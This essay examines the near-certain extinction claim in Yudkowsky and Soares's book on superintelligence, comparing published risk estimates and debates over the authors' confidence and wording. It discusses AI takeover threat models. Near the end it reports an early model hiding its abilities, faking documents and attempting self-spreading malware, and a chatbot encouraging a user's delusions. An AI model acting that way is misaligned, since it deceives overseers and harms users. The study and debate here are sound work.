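# Near-certain extinction in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": the claim, the published estimates and the charge of overconfidence

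## The book and its conditional claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone would die if someone built an artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly everything. Little, Brown and Company published the book in the United States on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The Penguin imprint Vintage sells it in Britain with the subtitle *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

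Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Yudkowsky co-founded it and has worked for more than twenty years on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals fit what people want. Soares, its president, has worked in the field for over a decade and was previously at Microsoft and Google. In 2023 both joined hundreds of others in signing an open letter that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

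Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book for politicians and the general public as much as for researchers. On the day it came out, MIRI published discussion questions for reading groups (*"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, 2025). With an audience that wide, many people will see only the title, which leaves out most of the claim's conditions.

### The thesis, clause by clause

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone in the world will die if "any company or group" in any country makes a superintelligence with methods resembling "current techniques" and an understanding of AI even "remotely like" the one people have now. They say they do not mean this as hyperbole, and they consider it the most direct extrapolation from what people know about AI and from how the institutions around it behave. They argue that today's methods produce AIs with goals nobody chose, and that humanity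 would lose the resulting conflict.

The words "any company or group" mean that it does not matter who builds superintelligence first. On this view, a careful laboratory that builds it with today's methods kills everyone just as surely as a reckless one. A laboratory that is careful enough to stop short is not a counterexample, because it never builds superintelligence. *The title is reasonable* defends the book, though its writer is somewhat less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. The essay makes the same point about several common objections to the claim, arguing that they are really reasons to think the claim's conditions will not be met.

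Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a critical review for the website Lawfare, quotes the book's definition of superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, including generalising from experience, inventing technology, making plans and improving itself. No existing system is the kind of AI that worries the book's authors. *The title is reasonable* interprets the "it" in the book's title differently, as an AI smart enough to defeat humanity with confidence, including a weaker one that could manoeuvre its way to more power without getting caught.

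Under the book's definition, someone still has to show that an AI better than any human at almost every mental task would defeat all humans together. Kraus lists this among the questions the book fails to settle, since intelligence is not the same as power. The essay's definition already includes the ability to defeat humanity, which leaves less to prove but limits the claim to machines that could win. It seems fairer to hold Yudkowsky and Soares to their own definition.

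"Current techniques" refers to the way companies make systems such as chatbots. Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a mathematical structure, and an automated process adjusts them over months as it works through trillions of words. The final numbers determine how the system behaves, but nobody can work out its behaviour by inspecting them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". *The title is reasonable* concedes that the book is a little unclear about where current techniques end. It interprets the term as covering any method that relies on so much opaque training that developers cannot make a decent guess at how powerful the next system will be or what it will do in unusual cases.

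The clause about present understanding adds a separate condition. If researchers learned to look inside a trained system and predict with fair confidence how its successor would act, their understanding would no longer resemble today's. The claim would then not apply, even if training methods stayed much the same.

This makes the claim narrower than the book's title, but also vaguer, because it doesn't specify how much people would have to learn before their understanding stopped being "remotely like" the present one. *The title is reasonable* accepts that someone could fairly agree with Yudkowsky that more understanding is necessary but disagree with him about how much. But if nobody fixes the amount in advance, defenders can protect the claim from any test. If a superintelligence turned out well, they could always reply that its builders must have understood AI far better than anyone does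 now.

Kraus raises the possibility that companies could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer, and repeat this many times. The training might then look familiar while the engineers knew much more than they do today, so it is unclear whether the book's conditional claim would cover a superintelligence built at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the process would help, because they think the AIs that people can safely test are different in kind from the first ones that could kill everyone. They would probably say that the claim does cover such a superintelligence. Someone more hopeful about the process could say that it does not, and could accept the claim without much alarm.

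In the title's last clause, "everyone" means every human being, with no survivors in bunkers or elsewhere to rebuild. Soares repeated this to Scripps News in September 2026 for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He said he means literally everyone, "like the last human drawing the last breath", and that people often don't believe him.

It is less clear how strongly to take the word "will". In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay published the same month, Soares wrote that death for everyone on Earth is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with methods like today's. Taken alone, that phrase could mean a probability of 55% or 99%. He also stated the condition differently, using "smarter-than-human AI", a looser term than superintelligence, and leaving out the clause about present understanding.

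The milder wording probably expresses the same strong belief rather than a retreat from it. The book's online supplement, as quoted in *The title is reasonable*, uses "most likely outcome" only a few lines after "overwhelmingly more likely". Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately attach no number to this belief.

### What the "if" leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. They do not assert that anyone will build it. In the same passage, they call the situation "not hopeless" because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it. They therefore want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

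Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect someone to develop superintelligence at some point. Company executives say they intend to build it and stand to profit, AI systems may speed up AI research itself, and no law of physics stands in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on dates. This forecast is a separate claim with its own evidence, and the thesis does not depend on it. Someone can accept the thesis while thinking that progress will stall or that governments will step in. It is also possible to be sure that superintelligence will arrive within a few years but reject the thesis, expecting people to live happily alongside it.

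Some arithmetic makes the difference concrete. The numbers here are illustrative and are nobody's estimate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence under the conditions in the thesis, and a 95% chance that everyone dies if they do. Leaving aside every other route to extinction, the overall chance is the product of the two:

0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, or 57%.

If governments signed a treaty that cut the chance of anyone building superintelligence by half, to 30%, the overall chance of extinction would also fall by half, to 28.5%. The chance of extinction if someone did build it would still be 95%, because the treaty gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be less deadly.

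An overall estimate of extinction risk does not reveal the conditional estimate behind it. If the chance that superintelligence is built stays at 60% and the chance of extinction given superintelligence is halved to 47.5%, the overall figure is again 28.5%. Two people could therefore both answer 28.5% when one agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares almost completely and the other thought humanity had slightly better than even odds of surviving a superintelligence. Anyone using a published estimate as evidence for or against the book needs to know what condition, if any, the estimate assumes.

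In this simplified example, the remaining 40% includes both futures in which nobody builds superintelligence and futures in which people build it later with much better methods and knowledge. Those later attempts could carry their own risk, which a full calculation would add to the 57%.

MIRI's policy work aims to lower the first number in the example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2026) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computation and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The agreement is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. If the plan worked, the book's thesis would not cover any superintelligence that developers eventually built.

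The distinction is easily lost in conversation. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Taken at face value, this unconditional estimate requires near-certainty both that somebody will build a lethal AI within Roose's lifetime and about what happens if they do. The book's thesis requires only the second, so showing that the remark to Roose was rash does not by itself refute the thesis.

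Estimates from other people raise the same problem. Scripps News reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, but the article gives no condition. Soares says that a "slightly weaker version" of his view has gone mainstream among AI researchers, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if people rush to build superintelligence. That estimate has a condition but no deadline.

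To turn Hubinger's figure into a conditional one, we would need to know how likely he thinks superintelligence is within the decade. If he put that at 20%, an overall risk of 10% would mean a 50% chance of extinction given superintelligence; if he put it at 90%, the chance would be about 11%. These figures are again illustrative, and they assume that any extinction would come from superintelligence. Soares's phrase "slightly weaker" also understates the difference, since a person who puts the conditional risk at 10% gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving.

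### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

Estimates differ in the event they are for as well as in their conditions. Extinction means the death of every human being, and is the only outcome that would make the thesis true. AI takeover means AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe, in ordinary use the broadest of these terms, means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

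Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so a person's probability for extinction can never be higher than their probability for existential catastrophe, but it can be far lower. If people lived on forever under AI systems that they could not influence, that would count as a takeover, and almost certainly as an existential catastrophe, even with billions of people alive. A catastrophe can also happen without a takeover. A government could use obedient AI to make a dictatorship permanent, and a terrorist could use it to design a pathogen.

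Scher and colleagues distinguish AI takeover from human extinction. Their central worry is AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, which they say would "plausibly" lead to extinction, either because the AIs killed people on purpose or because they pursued goals in which human survival played no part. The step from takeover to extinction needs its own argument. Someone who gave takeover an 80% chance and thought half of all takeovers would kill everyone would put the chance of extinction by that route at 40%. Quoting the 80% in support of the book would double their estimate of that risk.

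The same paper collects published estimates of different outcomes. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent machine learning researchers, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that things turn out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither figure is for extinction, and a disaster on the scale of civilisation could leave most people alive.

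In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The question assumed AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, a condition close to the book's, but it named extinction only as an example. A respondent who had a permanent dictatorship in mind could have answered 10% to the survey and 1% to a question about extinction without contradiction. Scher and colleagues nevertheless cite the survey among their sources for saying that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%.

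## Why the authors give a flat statement and not a probability

Yudkowsky and Soares state flatly that everyone will die if superintelligence is built, rather than giving a probability such as 95% or 99%. They do this partly because of how they think forecasting works and partly because of how they think people respond to warnings.

### Hard calls and easy calls

In the book's introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. A hard call depends on details that nobody can know in advance. An easy call is about the outcome, which people can sometimes predict without knowing how it will come about. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody knows how you will pick your numbers or which ones will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. If you drop an ice cube into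 hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will melt.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who reviewed the book, lists the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as hard calls. They are confident only about the outcome, human extinction, and do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will require a new kind of AI or just larger versions of today's language models, or what steps it would take to outwit people.

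Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found it attached to several different claims about that ending. Yudkowsky and Soares call it easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it would not dutifully serve its makers, and that it would repurpose the Earth, leaving no survivors. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reduces these to one easy call, that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. A reader may find only some of these calls easy. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would decide to, or that it would refuse to serve its makers.

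The distinction is a good answer to people who say the future is too uncertain to predict with confidence, because a person can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But someone still has to show that extinction is an easy call. The lottery is one because people can count the tickets. If ten million people each hold one ticket and one of them wins, each has a 99.99999% chance of losing. The ice cube is one because physicists have repeatedly tested the laws of heat. Nobody has a count or a tested law for superintelligence, so the prediction depends entirely on the book's argument about where an AI's goals come from and what it would do with them.

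Yudkowsky and Soares accept that easy calls can fail, but they don't say how often they expect this to happen. In the final chapter they offer as a ray of hope the example of Vesna Vulović, who in 1972 survived a plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. Quirk complains that the examples from physics suggest the kind of confidence people have in natural laws, and guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite that sure.

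### The warning about poison

Yudkowsky and Soares address this in their online supplement, on a page called *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* They write that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They mean it the way someone would who saw a friend lifting a vial of poison and shouted that the friend would die. A brilliant doctor could technically invent an unprecedented cure that left the friend alive but paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would stop to mention this while shouting, and the friend shouldn't drink the poison either way.

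The comparison is a good defence of leaving out a probability. People leave the exceptions out of urgent warnings all the time, and nobody accuses them of lying if the friend survives. The comparison is much less useful as a guide to how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are, because a sensible person would shout the same words about a poison that kills only half of those who drink it. It also gives no reason to think the probability is high, since the person shouting already knows from earlier deaths that the poison is deadly.

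Elsewhere on the page, Yudkowsky and Soares do express their confidence in words. They call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, and they write that "our real loved ones" will die, "with very high probability", unless the international community steps in. The second claim goes well beyond the book's conditional thesis, because it is true only if somebody also builds superintelligence while those loved ones are alive. They class the timing as a hard call, so it is odd that they include it in a claim they consider very probable.

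### Yudkowsky's objections to p(doom)

People who worry about AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", meaning the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe, often with no agreed event, date or condition. Yudkowsky dislikes the habit. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints in full a thread on X in which he says he spent two decades yelling at people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. His unease about such numbers goes back at least to his 2008 essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, so it would be unfair to suppose that he left the number out of the book just to make the title punchier.

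He gives five objections, and some of them apply to the book better than others.

He wants any estimate of doom to be conditional on what people do, because an overall figure does little to help someone decide how to act. This is fair, but it can't be why the book has no number. The book's thesis is already conditional, so a probability attached to it would be the kind of estimate he asks for. The writer who reprinted the thread recommends giving that conditional figure separately from the overall one. A commenter objected that developers will have different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, and that listeners would keep mistaking the conditional figure for a forecast of where the world is actually heading.

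Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen. One commenter had met people who gave a p(doom) of about 45%, apparently as a rough blend of a 50% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance of extinction. Anyone who heard only the 45% could easily take it for the chance that everyone dies. Another commenter compared this to two people who each report an average of seven and assume they agree, though their data may have nothing in common. This is a serious problem in casual conversation but a smaller one for a book, which has a couple of hundred pages to explain the model behind the number.

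One of his objections is about log-odds, the logarithm of an event's odds. The odds are the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are convenient because each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, which is the same as adding a number to their logarithm.

| Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Log-odds (base 10) |
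|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | 0.1% | about −3 |
| 1 to 99 | 1% | about −2 |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | about −0.95 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 to 1 | about 91% | 1 |

Suppose some piece of work improves humanity's odds of survival about tenfold, from 1:999 to 1:99. The log-odds (in base 10) rise by about one, but the chance of survival rises only from 0.1% to 1%. A tenfold improvement from even odds also adds one to the log-odds, but it raises the chance of survival by about 41 percentage points. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely may therefore find log-odds a more encouraging measure of progress, since the percentage hardly seems to change.

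Yudkowsky calls p(doom) figures "pretty rough log-odds" and says that forcing one's intuitions into such terms "may do violence to your own mind", and that he avoids doing so. Someone might feel that the odds of extinction lie somewhere between 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1. That belief is very vague, since the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, but in percentages it runs only from 99.0% to 99.99%, which looks very precise. If Yudkowsky's belief is anything like this, printing "99.5%" on the cover would have misrepresented how precisely he had worked it out.

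In the same discussion, a commenter called Orthonormal argued that Yudkowsky had himself helped start the fashion for p(doom). Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. Orthonormal recalled that the post also put success at remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. He has a point, since a person can aim to double the odds of survival without knowing what they are. But a reader told that humanity isn't going to solve the problem will reasonably conclude that the starting odds are terrible and want to know what they are.

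Others doubted that putting numbers on beliefs does any harm. One commenter had seen Yudkowsky take this position many times but had never read a longer defence of it, and thought that numbers make beliefs clearer and let people check whether they are consistent. Another replied that a number is only a summary, and that whenever one appears in an online post, about half the comments end up being about it. If Yudkowsky and Soares had printed 98%, reviewers might well have argued about that figure. Many reviewers argued about how confident the two were anyway, and had to guess at the number.

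Yudkowsky also objects that most people who exchange these estimates have never had the elementary training in calibration or prediction markets that would make their answers meaningful. Someone is well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. Similarly, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declines to give a p(doom) because he isn't particularly confident in his answer and he thinks the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. The objection about training is hard to apply to Yudkowsky himself, who has written about probability for years. An untrained person can also give a range, which the writer who reprinted the thread suggests doing because people mean very different things by words like "probably" and "very unlikely".

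Finally, Yudkowsky says that p(doom) works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying questions. A commenter who agreed had noticed people ignoring someone because that person's number was too high or too low for their taste. But leaving out the number doesn't solve this problem, because people can tell which side someone is on from "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" at least as quickly as from a percentage.

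### The question he would ask instead

Instead of asking for someone's p(doom), Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" He and Soares would presumably answer with something close to the treaty they propose in the book. Someone who thinks ordinary safety testing would be enough sees the problem very differently, and would reveal more of that view by saying so than by saying "10%".

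Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was not persuaded that the old question needed replacing. He thinks it is perfectly reasonable to ask someone for their probability of AI takeover, and he couldn't see why Yudkowsky objected, particularly as Yudkowsky has such strong opinions about it. He said it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk and never give a bottom-line estimate. His question avoids one common complaint about p(doom) because it specifies AI takeover as the event.

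Several commenters thought the substitute question was no clearer than the one it was meant to replace. One asked whose policy Yudkowsky had in mind, since a United Nations treaty, an American regulation and a decision by the heads of the leading laboratories are very different. The same commenter pointed out that people's answers depend on their whole picture of how AI will develop, which was also the problem with p(doom). Commenters also objected to the phrase "necessary and sufficient", because if any of several policies would work, none of them is necessary.

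The strongest complaint was that policies only change the probability of extinction, so asking what would prevent it requires a threshold. Does a policy "prevent" extinction if it leaves a 10% risk, or a 1% risk? One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that brought the chance of doom down to 50% or less, but could not find the source. Another person defended the question by comparing it to asking what it would take to fix a door, where nobody demands the probability that a new hinge will work. Someone else replied that doors are much easier than history, and imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France within fifty years. The second comparison seems closer to AI. People can usefully discuss policies without numbers, but when they disagree about whether a policy is enough, they have to discuss how much risk it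 leaves.

### Claiming an event and claiming confidence

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defends the flat statement differently. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had reviewed the book critically, he distinguishes between two theses: that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and that readers should believe this with more than 90% probability. Harms says the book argues only for the first. He even thinks that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial topic based on one book.

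This argument has some merit. A doctor who has seen the biopsy can tell a patient that a mole is cancerous without claiming that a two-minute explanation gives the patient enough evidence to be 90% sure. Harms says that MIRI's pessimism likewise comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and a reader can't get that experience from a short introductory book. Adler also writes that most readers can't be expected to match Yudkowsky and Soares's level of certainty.

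*The title is reasonable* gives some support to Harms's account. The essay quotes a passage from the online supplement about workshops where MIRI had mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, work on how to build an AI that lets people correct it. None of them came up with a really good idea. The essay's writer, who posts as Raemon, also remembers a line, perhaps in an earlier draft, that gave this experience as the real reason for MIRI's confidence, but he could no longer find it. He thinks the book should at least have mentioned the workshops, since many readers will wonder why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure.

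However, the distinction is hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky and Soares say they were doing. *Hard Calls and Easy Calls* states, on the supplement's opening page, that they wrote the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument". If so, readers can fairly ask whether the book's argument is strong enough to support its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares also make claims about confidence in their own voices, since "easy call" and "overwhelmingly more likely" both describe how sure someone can be. A critic who thinks the chance of extinction is 40% disagrees with those statements, and not just with their state of mind.

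Given Harms's distinction, it would be unreasonable to call the book a failure because a careful reader ends up at 50%. It is still reasonable to ask whether Yudkowsky and Soares, with all their evidence, ought to be nearly certain. Harms calls this question an *ad hominem* attack that has no bearing on the thesis. But nobody could confirm the thesis by waiting to see whether it comes true, because nobody would survive. The only way to assess it is to ask how probable the evidence makes it.

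### The figures other people credit to them

The book gives no probability, so other people have supplied one. Lists of p(doom) figures often put Yudkowsky at "over 95%", but the number can't be clearly traced to anything he has said or written. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits him with the view that misaligned AI has "a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone on Earth". The critic ties this to the talk of dying with dignity, so the phrase appears to be a reader's summary of the very gloomy 2022 post. Yudkowsky says he was never trying to give an absolute number in that post.

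In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Nanda, who had not finished the book, described his impression of the claim Yudkowsky and Soares were defending as "we will die with P>98%". Raemon answered that they may well believe this, but that the figure oversimplified the book's argument. None of these numbers should be quoted as a statement by Yudkowsky or Soares.

The most specific figure linked directly to Yudkowsky is the unconditional 99.5% he reportedly gave Kevin Roose. It shows that he will sometimes put a number on doom despite his objections, though it isn't an estimate for the book's thesis. Soares has been more willing to use figures, and once worked through another researcher's step-by-step estimate with his own probabilities. For the book's thesis, the best evidence of what the two men believe is still their wording in the supplement. "Overwhelmingly more likely" suggests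 a probability well above 90%, but it doesn't show whether they mean 95% or 99.9%, and the odds at those two probabilities differ by a factor of more than fifty.

### Plain speaking as a strategy

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a disagreement about tone between MIRI and more moderate groups, which he calls incrementalists. The incrementalists think a cautious approach keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. People at MIRI think the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. Alexander notes that each side sincerely believes what it says and doesn't want to adjust it for publicity, but also thinks its own message is the better publicity. This is a reason to discount both sides' views on publicity, since each would like its honest opinion to be persuasive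 and neither has had to choose between honesty and persuasion.

In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon responds to three complaints he had heard about the book's title: that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated, that they are so overconfident it will damage everyone's credibility, and that extreme views crowd out more careful ones. He rejects the charge of exaggeration outright, because their years of consistent writing make it clear that they believe the title. He denies that they made any obvious error in reasoning. He has more sympathy for the worry about extreme views, though he thinks public debate is at least as strongly biased towards assuming that everything will be fine.

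Raemon puts the chance that everyone would die at about 60%, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80%. He considered whether a title like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" might have won wider support and answered "maybe", but he thinks history counts against it. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares toned themselves down for about eight years because people told them they were bad at public relations, and they believe the result was that OpenAI started a race that made the world far more dangerous. They now hope to earn a reputation for candour, which they would lose if people caught them adjusting their beliefs to suit an audience. Raemon adds that political movements often benefit from a more extreme wing because it makes moderates' requests sound reasonable by comparison.

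Raemon also imagines a book from the 1950s called "Nuclear War Would Kill Us All". He thinks its title would have been wrong, but he wouldn't have thought its author unreasonable, especially if the text admitted that some people might survive in a ruined civilisation. This is a good argument for being charitable to authors, but it works less well as a defence of the real book's title, because the imagined title is false. Raemon himself says that correcting it would have been useful.

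Some commenters on *The title is reasonable* thought the flat wording would alienate people whose help Yudkowsky and Soares need. Nanda predicted that such a confident message would put many readers off. He said a claim that the risk is above 20% would be much easier to defend and would justify many of the same conclusions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, warned that intelligent readers would spot-check one weak claim, such as the claim that literally everyone would die, and dismiss the rest. He was especially concerned about employees of AI companies, who he thinks can reduce the risk if they come to care about it. He also said he has to add caveats whenever he agrees with the book, because he considers its title literally wrong. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, avoided this problem by shortening the title to "IABI", which omits "Everyone Dies".

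Soares replied to Greenblatt that they differ partly in what they are willing to call death. If an AI turned people into something that is to humans what dogs are to wolves, or sold digital copies of them to aliens, Soares would be happy to tell a general audience that "we'd die", particularly in a short format like a book title. He expects that mentioning the aliens would only confuse people. He also thinks it less likely than Greenblatt does that anyone would survive at all.

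Soares's reply slightly broadens the title's claim. He has since insisted that he means literally everyone, but by the standard in his reply, the title would also count as true in some futures where altered humans or copies of them still exist. It is easier to be nearly certain that everyone dies when more outcomes count as death. Soares does say that most of the less exotic possibilities involve what ordinary people would call dying, so the difference may be small in practice. Greenblatt also thought it was small, and he saw the real disagreement as being about whether people would survive in the normal sense.

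Soares was also frustrated that critics focused on his confidence. In a post that Raemon copied into the comments, he called it weird for someone to say that a technology they are building has a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone, including them, were stopped. This is a fair complaint about people who build AI and a reason for critics to state what they agree with, but it doesn't make the higher probability correct. Quirk, who doubts that a superintelligence would certainly turn on people, still wants nobody to build one, and asks who cares whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. Someone who agrees that the exact number doesn't matter has little reason to object to the title or to need it.

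One commenter, who thought the two sides were misunderstanding each other, argued for leaving out the hedges. People badly want to hear that they don't have to make sacrifices, the commenter wrote, so they will turn a careful message full of qualifications into something like "experts disagree, so carry on". On this view, a hedged statement can be more accurate than a flat one and still leave readers with a less accurate idea of what the speaker believes. Researchers could test this claim about how readers behave.

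### What is known about how readers respond

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about the book on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in the same survey before and after.

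The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

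Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though Kestin and Soares rightly say that ten people are too few to show a trend. On average, audience members also became somewhat more confident in their answers.

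The results suggest that an hour with Soares makes some people more worried, but they can't show that his bluntness was the cause. The survey had no control group, and everyone heard the same talk. The audience had chosen to come to an event about a book with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most people. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after the talk. The audience also heard Kestin's counterarguments, which made the event more balanced than the title alone. The average answer afterward was 57%, which is far from certainty. Harms might be pleased with that, since he thinks a newcomer shouldn't come away as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares.

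An earlier study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reports a survey in which AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after reading different texts about AI safety. They became very slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had made a difference. Their favorite text was an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The texts came from different writers and made different arguments, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of a writer's confidence.

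No published experiment appears to compare hedged and unhedged warnings about AI, so the effect of the book's flat wording seems to be untested. A simple experiment could give readers the same chapter of argument with one of three endings, assigned at random: "everyone will die", "everyone will probably die", or a numerical probability. Researchers could then ask readers how likely they think extinction is, how much they trust the writer, and whether they would support a treaty. The readers would need to include policymakers and AI company staff as well as the general public, because the two camps Alexander describes are partly arguing about different audiences.

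## The argument that is meant to make extinction near-certain

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to judge their argument, not how gloomy they sound. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they summarize it as follows. Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human, and at some point they will probably succeed. Current methods give people very little ability to choose what kind of future such an AI steers towards, and most of the futures it could steer towards are bad. The summary leaves out a step they defend elsewhere in the book, that people couldn't stop a superintelligence from getting its way.

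Since the thesis already assumes that researchers succeed, the near-certainty has to come from the claims about control, goals and power.

### Eight purple whales

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a reader who has heard hopeful stories from optimists and frightening ones from them shouldn't conclude that the chance of catastrophe must lie somewhere in the middle. Their example is a deliberately silly prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. People could fill books with stories in which this happens and stories in which it doesn't, but nobody would conclude that the chance is about 50%. The prediction is so specific that it will almost certainly fail unless whoever has the most influence over the future is trying to make it come true.

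Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome from superintelligence is just as specific. In their view, every hopeful story has the future follow one narrow path when many others are open, so they give much the same answer to each. They add in a footnote that a reader who can't get beyond fifty-fifty already has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. But they think someone who only compares the number of stories hasn't engaged with the arguments on either side.

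They are right that nobody can estimate a probability by counting stories, and that a middling probability isn't a neutral starting point. But the whales seem absurd mainly because nobody is trying to produce them. If a rich government set up a programme to breed purple whales and keep exactly eight, the prediction would be more plausible, though just as specific. Many people, including most of those building AI, want it to leave humanity alive. The example can't show that survival is unlikely until someone shows that the builders' wishes won't carry over into the AI.

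People also disagree about which outcome would be surprising. In a discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, one participant said the long shots that might reduce the risk all looked "totally wild". Another replied that they didn't accept doom was clearly the default.

How narrow the target is depends partly on what people need from the AI. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a modest requirement, that the AI follow instructions which rule out behaviour such as sabotage or copying itself out of its developer's control. It doesn't have to share human values. This is a wider target than a perfect set of values, but hitting it still requires control over what training produces. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about writing such instructions, and less sure how to check that an AI which follows them in safe situations will keep doing so in dangerous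 ones.

### The red barn

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers lack that control because many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks from its owner or seeing bright colours. They think it would most likely end up with a large mixture of preferences.

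The barn turns red in every case, so the owner can't tell the cases apart and has no reason to correct any of them. The difference appears later, when the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings and can get what it likes without painting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in human evolution, where selection for reproduction produced a species that uses birth control.

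One objection is that companies already train chatbots to be helpful, and the chatbots mostly are. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that in ordinary conditions, an AI that deeply wants to help would act the same way as an AI with odd drives that happen to make it helpful. The two would differ only in unusual conditions, where Yudkowsky and Soares find the evidence worrying. ChatGPT will agree that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but it has encouraged them in long conversations. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 hid its abilities, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic said it believed that the final version behaved roughly in line with other models already in use.

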